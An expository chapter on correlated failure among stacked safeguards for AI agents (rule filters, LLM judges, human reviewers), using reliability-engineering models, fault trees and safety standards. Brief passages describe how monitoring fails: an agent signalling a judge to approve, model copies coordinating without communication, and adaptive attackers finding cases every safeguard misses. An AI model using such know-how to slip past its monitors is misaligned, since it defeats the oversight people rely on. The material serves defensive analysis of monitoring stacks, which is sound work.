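# Entanglement between safeguards: how to detect it and how to reduce it

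## What it means for safeguards to be entangled

Safeguards against the same harm are entangled when a dependence between them makes them fail together more often than their separate failure rates would suggest. This matters for AI because developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement for an AI agent that can act on a company's computers: a rule layer that searches each proposed action for dangerous patterns, one or more language models, called judges, that read the action and return a verdict, and sometimes a human reviewer. Each of these is a safeguard, a component meant to prevent or catch a harmful outcome. Safeguards against the same harm form a stack, and the harm occurs only if all of them miss it. Engineers call building such stacks defence in depth.

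Suppose a stack has three safeguards and each misses 10% of harmful cases. If they fail independently, the second misses 10% of the cases that get past the first, and the third misses 10% of those that get past the second, so 0.1% of harmful cases get past all three. Now suppose a test of the whole stack finds that 5% get past all three. The safeguards often miss the same cases, so the risk is 50 times what the operator assumed, even though each one still misses 10%, as its own test showed. Half of the cases the first safeguard misses also get past the other two, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

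The 50-fold example is invented and comes from the Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglements*, a page on a website about handing work to AI systems. Yang found a real but smaller gap with two judges that each missed 10.5% of harmful actions. 5.2% of harmful actions got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

If safeguard *i* misses a case with probability *m*ᵢ and all failures are independent, the case gets through with probability equal to the product of the *m*ᵢ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this product as the claim behind layering, and says that everyone recommends layers but nobody states what a layer is worth. An example in Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much the result can depend on independence. It compares one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01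 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent, they all fail with probability 0.0000000001, which is a hundred million times lower than for the single technique. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the probability stays at 0.1, which is ten times higher than for the single technique.

The word "entanglement" in this sense comes from the Delegation Risk Framework, an undated site by Ozzie Gooen. At the time, Gooen led the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit for forecasting research, according to the Foresight Institute's profile page *Ozzie Gooen*. He wrote the site in a few days with substantial help from the language model Claude, and the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site* describes the formulas and numbers as "illustrative, not validated". The site also proposes correlation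 levels that should alarm an operator, but cites no data for them. Its vocabulary is still useful because it groups together several problems that people usually treat separately.

Engineers have long studied much of this subject under the name common-cause failure, which the Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary* defines as a single event that makes several components fail at once. For example, a flood can disable both a generator and its backup. Dependent failure is a wider engineering term that also covers a fault in one component that makes the next one fail. Entanglement includes both, as well as cases where components work together against the people who rely on them. AI researchers use other terms. Dung and Mai write of shared failure modes, while Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, instead study how much the safeguards in a stack differ in what they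 miss.

### Three routes to joint failure

Two judges may be built from the same base model, the large pretrained network that developers turn into finished products. If the base model never learned in training that a certain cloud command deletes the backups along with the data, both judges are likely to approve the command, even if they never communicate. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Types of Entanglement* compares this to two clerks who trained at the same institution, use the same manual and miss the same kind of fraud because the manual omits it. The base model and the manual are shared dependencies. A cloud provider can also be one, as can a belief held by everyone on the design team.

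Dung and Mai draw a useful distinction between general and specific failure modes. AI debate, a training method in which two systems argue before a human judge, depends on it being easier to persuade a human of a truth than of a falsehood. If it is not, debate fails, but techniques that don't involve debate can still work. A sudden jump in the abilities of AI systems is a more general threat, since it could defeat techniques built in very different ways. Two safeguards can therefore look quite different and still depend on the same general assumption, such as that no sudden jump will occur.

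A shared dependency can also have no effect until conditions change. Two judges that draw on the same pool of computing power may work well until heavy traffic makes both run out of time, so a test on a quiet day would miss the problem.

The next route is influence, which can run in only one direction. Suppose a reviewer approves case files after reading only a summary by the clerk who prepared them. The reviewer cannot catch what the clerk left out, even if the clerk honestly included everything that seemed important. Similarly, an AI judge may receive an agent's own account of what it is about to do instead of the raw action. An error in the account then leads to an error in the verdict, but a lapse by the judge does not change the account. Over time, the influence may run both ways. If an agent's training rewards whatever the judge approves, and developers then retrain the judge on the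 agent's output, the two can drift towards each other, much as a clerk learns over the years how to word things for a particular reviewer.

Text that accompanies a case can also push a judge towards the right answer, which makes it harder to measure how good the judge is. In Yang's collection, each action came with a human-written description, and for 126 of the 560 harmful actions the description contained a word that gave the threat away. Yang blanked the descriptions before collecting the verdicts used for the main results. Otherwise every judge might have caught those cases from the same hint, which an agent intent on harm would be unlikely to supply.

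The remaining route is coordination, in which components act together against the interests of the people who rely on them. An inspector and a company may have an understanding that the inspector will write up small violations to fill a quota and ignore the large ones. Similarly, an AI agent might place a signal in its output that an AI judge treats as a reason to approve. Two copies of one model that face the same situation can also reason their way to the same policy without communicating, which makes coordination hard to tell from a shared dependency. The Delegation Risk Framework lists the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a real case of capture, in which an overseer comes to share the interests of those it oversees.

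Whether a stack of safeguards is entangled depends on how often its members miss the same cases, not on whether any of the three routes connects them. Two judges with the same base model may miss different cases if their later training or instructions differ enough, and safeguards with no link can miss the same ones because some cases are hard for all of them. The right remedy depends on why they miss together. For example, a second base model doesn't help a reviewer who reads only the author's summary.

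### Agreement and joint misses

How often two safeguards agree doesn't measure how entangled they are, because two excellent safeguards agree nearly all the time just by being right. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful cases, independently. They agree on about 98% of harmful cases, and only one harmful case in ten thousand gets past both. Now suppose another two each miss 30%, with 20% of all harmful cases missed by both. This pair agrees on only 80% of harmful cases, yet lets through two thousand times as many.

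A subtler version of the mistake is to correlate the verdicts over a mixture of harmful and harmless cases. Suppose that half the cases in a test are harmful, that each of two safeguards misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones, and that all errors are independent. The correlation between their verdicts is 0.64, which looks like strong entanglement but arises only because both safeguards usually classify cases correctly. Any measurement of joint misses therefore has to use only harmful cases.

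One also has to decide what counts as a miss. A safeguard misses a harmful action if it lets the action run and catches it if it blocks the action, but many judges can also refer a case to a human. Yang observes that how to score a referral depends on whether a human is there to receive it. In a stack with no human reviewer, referring a harmful action does not stop it, so the referral counts as a miss.

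### The correlation between two safeguards' misses

The usual measure for a pair of safeguards is φ, the correlation between their misses. Each safeguard gets a 1 for every harmful case it misses and a 0 for every one it catches. Testing both safeguards on the same cases gives two columns of ones and zeros, and φ is the Pearson correlation between the columns. A value of 0 means the misses are uncorrelated, and 1 means both safeguards miss exactly the same cases.

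The link between φ and the joint miss rate follows from the definition of a correlation, which is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of the two safeguards. For columns of ones and zeros the covariance is P(both miss) − p₁p₂, and the standard deviations are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

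Alotaibi and Ahmed state this identity for two safeguards that examine the same input and point out that the familiar multiplication is the special case φ = 0. The term after the plus sign is the contribution from correlation.

If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases, the product is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With a φ of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. This means 3.7% of harmful cases get past both, nearly four times the 1% expected if the safeguards were independent. The second safeguard still helps, since the first alone would let through 10%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed put it, correlation shrinks the gain from a second safeguard without removing it. When φ is negative, one safeguard tends to succeed where the other fails, and the joint miss rate is lower than the product.

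The same φ raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are good. If each safeguard has a miss rate of only 1%, independence would give a joint rate of 0.01%, but a φ of 0.3 raises it to about 0.31%, some 31 times as much. If an operator improves each safeguard separately without changing φ, the true risk will fall, but the estimate from multiplying the individual miss rates will fall faster, so it will understate the risk by a growing factor.

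φ can reach 1 only when both safeguards have the same miss rate. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the smaller, the largest possible value is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). For example, if a judge misses 1% of harmful cases and a crude filter misses half of them, including every case the judge misses, the filter is worthless as a backup. Yet φ for the pair is only about 0.10, the highest value possible with these miss rates. Yang therefore reports φ alongside its attainable maximum.

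The identity also covers only two safeguards at a time, and only when both examine the same input. If one safeguard rewrites a prompt before passing it on, the next examines a different text, and figures from separate tests no longer combine in this way. Checking every pair also can't establish that three safeguards are independent as a group. Suppose harmful cases come in four equally common types. Safeguard A misses types 1 and 2, B misses types 1 and 3, and C misses types 1 and 4. Each misses half of all harmful cases, and both safeguards in any pair miss the same quarter, which is exactly the product of their miss rates, so φ is 0 for every pair. But all three miss type 1, so a quarter of harmful cases get through, whereas multiplying their miss rates would give an eighth.

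### Why false alarms combine differently

A stack can also go wrong by blocking something harmless. That takes only one safeguard firing, whereas a harmful case gets through only if every safeguard misses it. In a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace an accident back to the failures that caused it, the false alarm sits above an OR gate and the missed harm above an AND gate.

Each safeguard an operator adds tends to lower the joint miss rate and raise the false alarm rate. Three independent safeguards that each wrongly block 5% of harmless cases will together block about 14% of them. Correlated false alarms reduce this total, and if all three safeguards wrongly block exactly the same cases, it stays at 5%. Overlap can therefore make a stack more pleasant to use while making it worse at catching harm, so an operator who judges the stack by complaints about needless blocking may come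 to prefer an entangled one. But two safeguards can have correlated false alarms without correlated misses, or the reverse, so tests on harmless cases can't replace tests on harmful ones.

All of this assumes that one objection is enough to stop an action. Some operators instead have several judges vote and block an action only if a majority objects. With three judges, a harmful action then gets through whenever two of them miss it, even if the third catches it. Such a panel may raise fewer false alarms, but this chapter's arithmetic for stacks doesn't apply to it. Multiplying the three miss rates would understate its risk even if the judges were independent.

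## Probability models of joint failure

The correlation φ measures how often two safeguards miss the same cases. To explain why they do, or to predict what a third safeguard would add, an operator also needs a model of how joint failures arise. Engineers developed the main models for redundant hardware and software, and the models differ in where the dependence comes from.

### The beta factor

In the simplest model, a fixed fraction of each safeguard's failures, called the beta factor (β), comes from a common cause that makes every safeguard fail at once. All other failures are independent. According to City St George's, University of London, beta factors appear in the early literature on redundant hardware, where the common cause might be a flood or a loss of power.

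Suppose each of two safeguards fails with probability *p*. The common cause strikes with probability β*p*, and each safeguard fails on its own with probability (1 − β)*p*. Both fail if the common cause strikes or if two separate failures happen to coincide, so to a close approximation

P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and β is 10%, so that 90% of each safeguard's failures are independent, a common cause makes both fail 0.1% of the time and independent failures coincide another 0.0081% of the time. The joint failure rate is therefore about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

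The common cause also sets a minimum joint failure rate. A third safeguard of the same kind lowers the rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas under independence it would lower it from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Halving each safeguard's failure rate while β stays at 10% helps more, cutting the joint failure rate by about half. When failures are rare, φ is almost equal to β, and in this example it is 0.099.

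This model represents all dependence with one number, β, and assumes that the common cause always disables every safeguard. That assumption suits a power cut better than a shared base model, which may make two judges more likely to miss a case without making either certain to miss it. The model also doesn't identify the common cause. Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, so they have little data for a new kind of safeguard.

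### Cases that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can fail together even if no single event disables them all. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that programs that separate teams write independently to the same specification may not fail independently. Designers of critical systems such as flight controls had hoped that separating the teams would be enough to make the failures independent.

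The model describes a population of programs that teams might write to the specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the fraction of those programs that fail on it. For safeguards, θ is the difficulty of a case, meaning the chance that a safeguard picked at random from the population misses it. The average of θ over all cases is *p*, the average miss rate of the safeguards in the population.

Now pick two safeguards at random and give both the same case. Since the two picks are independent, both safeguards miss that case with probability θ(*x*)². The joint miss rate is the average of this over all cases, E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

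P(both miss) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the two safeguards failed independently. A variance can't be negative, so on average two safeguards from the same population fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two probabilities are equal only if every case that can come up is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Each safeguard then misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of cases. Both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, whereas independence predicts 0.35%. φ is about 0.39, even though the safeguards miss independently within each group. The correlation appears when the groups are mixed, because a miss by one safeguard is evidence that the case is hard. About 85% of a safeguard's misses are hard cases, and the other safeguard misses half of those.

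With *n* safeguards, the joint miss rate is the average of θⁿ. In the example, a third safeguard halves this rate, from 2.5% to 1.25%. If the safeguards were independent, it would cut the rate seventeenfold. Each further safeguard roughly halves the rate again, because almost all the cases that still get past every safeguard are hard ones. If some cases defeat every possible safeguard of this kind, the joint miss rate cannot fall below the share of those cases, and the beta-factor model has a similar floor. The beta-factor example is almost the same as a difficulty model in which 0.1% of cases have θ = 1 and all others have θ = 0.009.

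Dependence increases with how much difficulty varies between cases, and high difficulty alone doesn't create any. Safeguards that each missed every case with probability 0.3 would be poor but independent. Very good safeguards can fail together far more often than they would if they were independent. Eckhardt and Lee give an example using a distribution they considered reasonable for software, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and even the worst inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. A single program then fails on about 0.02% of inputs. By the formula above, two programs fail together on about six inputs in a million, which is about 145 times the rate under independence, even though φ is only 0.03.

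Eckhardt and Lee themselves apply this distribution to programs that vote, where the system fails if a majority of the programs fail. They calculate that getting below one failure in a billion inputs takes seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. Unlike a stack, a voting system can also get worse as programs are added. If more than half of the population of programs fails on an input, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Eckhardt and Lee construct an example in which seven programs do better than any larger number.

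They had no data on θ, so their distributions were assumptions. Experiments with separately written programs, the best known being the Knight–Leveson experiment, later supplied some. To study AI safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests to attack Vicuna-7B, a small open language model, behind each of seven safeguards. Some requests got through more easily than others even with no safeguard present. Among pairs that didn't include the guard model (a language model trained to classify prompts and responses), adjusting for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards' failures. On a second model with stronger safety training, difficulty explained only about half as large a share, so the 71% shouldn't be assumed to hold for other systems.

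The theorem is also about averages over pairs of programs. Two particular programs can fail on entirely separate inputs even if the average joint failure rate in their population is above *p*². An operator who has already chosen two safeguards can't deduce their joint miss rate from the theorem, though it gives good reason to doubt that the rate equals the product of their individual miss rates.

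### Cases that are hard for only one safeguard

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both safeguards from one population, so whatever is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and let the two programs come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, a project might require teams to use different programming languages or testing techniques, in the hope that what is difficult for one method is easy for another.

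The derivation hardly changes. On a given case, both safeguards miss with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*), and averaging over cases gives

P(both miss) = *p*_A·*p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. If the methods are identical, it becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which means cases hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The joint miss rate is then lower than it would be if the methods failed independently.

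Suppose the earlier example's two safeguards have hard cases that don't overlap, each still 10% of the total. Each safeguard still misses 5.9% of cases. On the 80% of cases that are easy for both, both miss with probability 0.01 × 0.01. On the other 20%, which are hard for one and easy for the other, both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.01. The total is about 0.11%, less than a third of the 0.35% expected under independence and about 1/23 of the rate when the hard cases coincide.

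Partial overlap gives results in between. The table keeps both miss rates at 5.9% and varies only the share of one safeguard's hard cases that are also hard for the other.

| Hard cases in common | Both miss | φ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 0.39 |
| Half | 1.3% | 0.17 |
| One in ten | 0.35% | 0 |
| None | 0.11% | −0.04 |

The row where one in ten of the hard cases overlap represents independence, because a tenth of all cases are hard for the second safeguard and chance alone would produce that overlap. Two methods that differ on half of their hard cases still have a joint miss rate nearly four times that of independent ones. Once φ falls below zero, it barely reflects the gains from diversity. Between the last two rows, the joint miss rate falls by more than two thirds, while φ changes by only 0.04.

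Littlewood and Miller also point out that programs and inputs play symmetrical roles in the theory. Two programs given the same input fail together more often than chance because inputs differ in difficulty. Likewise, one program given two inputs fails on both more often than chance because programs differ in quality.

### Working by type of case

No one can write down θ for every possible case, but an operator may know how a safeguard performs on broad types of case. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply the covariance formula separately to each type of attack for a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. For each type, they multiply the two detectors' miss rates and add the covariance within that type. They then average the results, weighting each type by how common it is.

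The split is useful because the covariance within a type is zero if at least one detector is equally likely to miss every attack of that type. In the example where the same cases are hard for both safeguards, an operator could recover the true joint miss rate of 2.5% from separate tests of each safeguard, provided the tests gave miss rates for easy and hard cases. With only the overall miss rate of 5.9% for each safeguard, an operator who assumed independence would estimate 0.35%.

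The types have to be narrow enough, though. Suppose half of the hard cases defeat both safeguards every time and the other half defeat neither. Each safeguard's miss rate on hard cases is still 50%, but both now miss the same half, so the overall joint miss rate is 5%. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that types should also reflect conditions at the time of the attack, such as heavy network traffic, since these can weaken both detectors at once. In 2004 they found that the few published evaluations of detectors often reported performance only as an average.

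### Bounds that need no assumptions

Some limits on joint failure hold whatever the dependence. The cases that both safeguards miss are a subset of those that each one misses, so they can't be more common than the misses of the better safeguard. If the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, some of the misses have to overlap. Together these give

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

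If two safeguards each miss 1% of cases, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1%. The upper limit is a hundred times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. Testing the safeguards separately can therefore show only that the pair will miss no more cases than the better one does alone. The lower limit is above zero only for very poor safeguards, whose miss rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if one misses 60% of cases and the other misses 70%, at least 30% of cases must get past both.

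Miss rates for each type of case can tighten the upper limit on the joint miss rate. Littlewood and Strigini take the smaller of the two safeguards' miss rates on each type and average these across types. In the example where the safeguards find different cases hard, for each type at least one safeguard has a miss rate of 1%, so the joint miss rate can't exceed 1%. This limit is well above the model's 0.11%, but it shows, without assuming independence even within a type, that the pair misses fewer cases than either safeguard alone. If both safeguards find the same cases hard, the limit stays at 5.9%.

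*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies similar bounds to AI agents, with a care-home robot as the example. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies, another checks that the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings, and the third controls its movements. With illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, all three layers succeed at least 77% of the time, however their failures are related. If the layers failed independently, the figure would be 78.7%, so dropping that assumption lowers the figure by less than two percentage points.

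The bound is this tight because the layers guard against different dangers and all of them have to work, so the risk is the chance that at least one fails, which can't exceed the sum of the failure rates. If three safeguards with the same failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% were stacked against one harm, the chance that all fail would be 0.04% if they failed independently, but could be as high as 5%, or 125 times higher, without that assumption. Correlation between failures raises the risk in a stack but, as with false alarms, lowers it when any one failure is enough for harm. A reassuring bound for an agent whose layers guard against different dangers therefore can't be applied to a stack.

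Bensalem and colleagues also propose a higher floor that adds in how often pairs of layers fail together. This floor isn't valid, because with their own numbers it comes to 83.0%, above the exact value of 82.6%.

### Finding values for the models

The most important quantities in all the models have to be measured. Littlewood and Strigini call the difficulty functions unknowable in practice, since they would have to describe in minute detail how a detector performs against every possible attack. They still consider the models useful, because a comparison between two designs can hold over a wide range of values even if the exact values are unknown.

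Testing the whole stack avoids the need for these models, but confirming a low failure rate takes many tests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand times. A system with exactly that failure rate would pass 4,600 tests in a row only 1% of the time. Confirming a rate of one in ten thousand with the same confidence takes about 46,000 tests. Testers completed a trial of this kind for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

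Multiplication is tempting partly because it requires far fewer tests. By the same calculation, about 460 harmful cases without a miss are enough to show that a safeguard misses no more than 1%. Multiplying two such results gives a joint miss rate of no more than 0.01%. Testing that claim directly would take 46,000 cases, so the assumption of independence replaces roughly 45,000 tests.

An exact alternative is to multiply conditional rates, starting with the first safeguard's miss rate, then the second's miss rate on the cases the first missed, and so on. Bensalem and colleagues use the equivalent formula for their layers. They explain that its inputs are hard to estimate for AI agents because each step depends on earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent samples, and because the same instruction can produce different plans on different runs. Developers also have to estimate the rates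 again if they replace the underlying model.

### When an adversary chooses the cases

All the averages above assume a fixed distribution of cases. Eckhardt and Lee, for example, draw every input at random from the same distribution. This assumption may be reasonable for a reactor, whose faults don't depend on what its safety software handles badly, but attackers can look for the cases that safeguards miss.

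Unlike some security specialists, Littlewood and Strigini think probability applies to deliberate attacks, because the defender doesn't know which attack will come next, or when. But they accept that attackers control the mix of attacks and may exploit a weakness intensively from when they find it until someone fixes it.

Changing the mix of easy and hard cases alters φ as well as the miss rates. In the example where both safeguards find the same 10% of cases hard, if an attacker learns to send only hard cases, each safeguard misses 50% and both miss 25%, ten times as many as before. Yet φ falls from 0.39 to 0, because every case is now equally hard. An operator who watched only the correlation would think the stack had improved. If the safeguards find different cases hard, an attacker who sends only cases that one of them finds hard gets 0.5% past both, up from 0.11%. Diversity therefore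 still helps a great deal, provided the attacker can't construct cases that are hard for both.

The correlation between failures also depends on the threat. The internet's directory of addresses relies on 13 root servers, any one of which can keep the service going. Littlewood and Strigini note that fires and floods at separate sites are close to independent, so they will almost never disable all 13. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort required for one. A flaw common to all the servers makes their failures almost perfectly correlated, because an attacker who finds it needs little more effort to disable all 13 than to disable one.

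With an adaptive attacker, it can be unclear what a correlation measures. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities. The first is whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard when the attacker writes a new prompt for each one. The second is how often the safeguards fail together on identical prompts, which is what the formula linking φ to the joint miss rate requires. The third is the attacker's success rate against the assembled stack, where a single prompt has to get past every safeguard. Neither of the first two gives the third. Two safeguards might each fall to prompts that the other would have caught, so the first test can show strong correlation even if few prompts get past both.

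In their experiments, the strength of a single safeguard also varied with the attacker. One automated attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no safeguard and on 3% with the guard model in place. A different attack, in which another language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded on 19% against the same guard with a thirtieth of the search budget.

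## Finding shared dependencies by inspection

An operator can look for shared dependencies before any safeguard fails, using design documents and a list of what each safeguard relies on. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear power plants, explains that a common-cause failure needs both a cause, such as a software fault, and a coupling factor, the condition that lets the cause reach several components. Nobody can list every fault in advance, but coupling factors are features of the design, so an analyst can often find them in a diagram, a contract or a list of user accounts.

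### A dependency table

Suppose a company places four safeguards between an AI agent and the company's servers: a rule filter, judge A, judge B and a human reviewer. The company chose base models from two developers to make the judges different. The table shows what each safeguard relies on, and a dash means it uses nothing of that kind. Training data means the examples the company used to adapt each base model, and labels are the verdicts contractors attached to those examples.

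| Dependency | Rule filter | Judge A | Judge B | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | Model X | Model Y | – |
| Training data | – | Example set 1 | Example set 1 | – |
| Provider | – | Company P | Company Q | – |
| Host | Server 1 | Server 1 | Server 2 | Office laptop |
| Credentials | Service account | Service account | Service account | Personal login |
| Evidence source | Action log | Action log | Action log | Judge A's summary |
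| Labels | – | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | – |
| Design team | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 2 | Team 3 |

The judges have different base models and providers, as the company intended, but they learned from the same examples, so a kind of harm missing from those examples is unfamiliar to both. One team also wrote the instructions for both judges. The filter and judge A run on the same server. All three automated safeguards read the same log and run under the same account, so anyone who steals the account's password can switch off all three.

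No row has the same entry in all four columns, but a single fault can still defeat the whole stack because the reviewer sees only what judge A writes. Anything that misleads or disables judge A also affects the reviewer, even though the two have no entry in common.

### Minimal cut sets

A fault tree shows such indirect links. The top event is the one to avoid, a harmful action that runs. An AND gate below it joins the failures of the four safeguards, and an OR gate below each safeguard joins its own mistakes with the failure of anything it relies on. Suppose, pessimistically, that a safeguard lets the action run if it gives no answer, and that the reviewer approves whenever judge A's summary is wrong or missing.

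A cut set is a group of faults that together cause the top event. It is minimal if the event no longer follows once any one of the faults is taken away. In this tree the reviewer always fails when judge A does, so harm requires only that the filter and both judges fail. Let F, A and B stand for their own mistakes, S for a failure of server 1, C for misuse of the service account's credentials, L for a false or incomplete log, D for a gap in the training data and T for an oversight by Team 2. With a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and", the harmful action runs if

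(F + S + C + L) · (A + D + T + S + C + L) · (B + D + T + C + L).

Multiplying this out and dropping every combination that contains a smaller one leaves eight minimal cut sets.

| Faults needed | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| One | C; L |
| Two | S and B; S and D; S and T; F and D; F and T |
| Three | F, A and B |

If the four safeguards had nothing in common, there would be only one minimal cut set, with four members. Here, either of two faults can defeat all four safeguards on its own. The reviewer's own mistakes appear in none of the sets, so under these assumptions the reviewer never catches a harmful action that the other three miss.

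Single-member cut sets matter even when the fault is rare. Suppose the filter and the judges each miss 10% of harmful cases through their own mistakes, D and T each have a probability of 1%, and S, C and L each have a probability of 0.1%. The probabilities of the cut sets then add up to about a 0.5% chance that a harmful action runs. Separate mistakes by the filter and both judges contribute 0.1%, while C and L together contribute 0.2%, although each is a hundred times rarer than a mistake by one judge. If the reviewer read the action log instead of the summary and independently missed 10% of harmful cases, every set except L would also need a mistake by the reviewer, and the total would fall to about 0.14%. Both totals assume that the safeguards' own mistakes are independent, so the true figures could be higher if some cases are hard for all the safeguards.

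Some programs build these trees automatically. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes one in which the user names each common cause and the faults it triggers, either all together or in a cascade. For example, debris from a burst aircraft engine can disable several components at once. The program generates fault trees that include these causes and calculates the probability of the top event. It treats all other faults as independent, so if the user leaves out a dependency within a stack, the calculated risk is likely to be too low.

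Single-member cut sets also occur in real designs. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) examined a system with two redundant divisions that inform a nuclear plant's operators about the reactor. It found five software faults that could each defeat both divisions. In one, both divisions' calculators give misleading values for the water level in the reactor vessel. The paper attributes this vulnerability to a lack of hardware and software diversity between the divisions. The designers had relied on two other systems as diverse backups, but the paper recommends making the two divisions different from each other, because operators get their information from these divisions first.

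### How engineers carry out the analysis

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, calls this work dependent failure analysis. ISO lists it in the scope of part 9 of the current edition, published in 2018. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* gives the standard's definition of dependent failures as failures whose joint probability isn't the product of their separate probabilities. This is slightly broader than entanglement because it also covers failures that coincide less often than they would if they were independent.

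Dependent failure analysis checks whether a single event or cause can lead to a violation of a safety goal by affecting elements that should be independent, according to exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*. The assessor first chooses these elements, such as two redundant sensors. Embitel's *How Important Is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262*, a supplier's guide, describes a worksheet with separate sheets for common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one element makes another fail. Engineers must also explain why they chose each pair of elements.

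The assessor then works through the design in two directions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* explains that a top-down pass starts from the undesired event and looks for possible causes, while a bottom-up pass starts from known causes and coupling factors and follows their effects. The bottom-up pass needs more design detail but may find failures the top-down pass missed, so assessors generally need both.

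Checklists help with the bottom-up pass. The 2018 edition of part 9 lists seven groups of things that can start a dependent failure, including shared resources, shared information inputs and components of identical type. In the invented stack, server 1 is a shared resource and the action log is a shared input. If both judges used model X, they would count as components of identical type. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source project for vehicle software, tells engineers to use every entry that applies and add any that are missing. Guidance on how much dependence is acceptable is harder to find.

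ISO 26262 also fits AI safeguards poorly in one respect. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. They object that the standard calls for engineers to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for software that recognises pedestrians. Such software will sometimes fail in a new combination of conditions, however much engineers improve it. A judge that misses 10% of harmful actions will also keep missing some after improvements, so an assessor can't treat each miss as a defect to remove.

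One of their examples shows how much a safety estimate can depend on an inspector's opinion that two components are different. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Because they are a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, the example assumes for a first analysis that they fail independently. It then estimates that the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data. The assumption could be wrong, since heavy rain might weaken all three sensors.

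#### Scoring the beta factor

Part 6 of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, provides a questionnaire that converts an inspection into an estimate of β, the fraction of failures that come from a common cause. According to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024), an assessor answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including separation, diversity, training and environmental testing. For example, the assessor records whether the signal cables of redundant channels follow separate routes, whether different people maintain each channel at different times, and whether the designers of different channels worked without communicating.

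The points for each answer depend on whether the system has diagnostic tests that detect dangerous failures. The assessor adds up the points and derives one β for failures that the tests detect and another for those they don't. The assessor then multiplies each β by the rate of the corresponding failures and adds the results to get the rate of common-cause failures.

Many of the questions would make sense for a stack of AI safeguards, but the points wouldn't necessarily carry over. IEC (2010) describes the method as one for hardware-related failures, so it wasn't designed for two judges that learned from the same examples. Govardhan Rao and colleagues also complain that the standard doesn't explain where the points for each question come from, which makes it hard to add new ones. They propose 33 more questions, many of them about human factors, and a different formula, which caps β at 10%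 for an industry with a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one. These limits also come from judgement and experience.

As of October 2026, the 2010 edition of part 6 is still the published one. Voting on a third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The third edition adds methods for estimating β for redundant parts that share a circuit board and for complex semiconductors. A new edition of part 2, on the same timetable, introduces requirements on common-cause failures in an annex (IEC, 2026).

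#### Aviation and nuclear power

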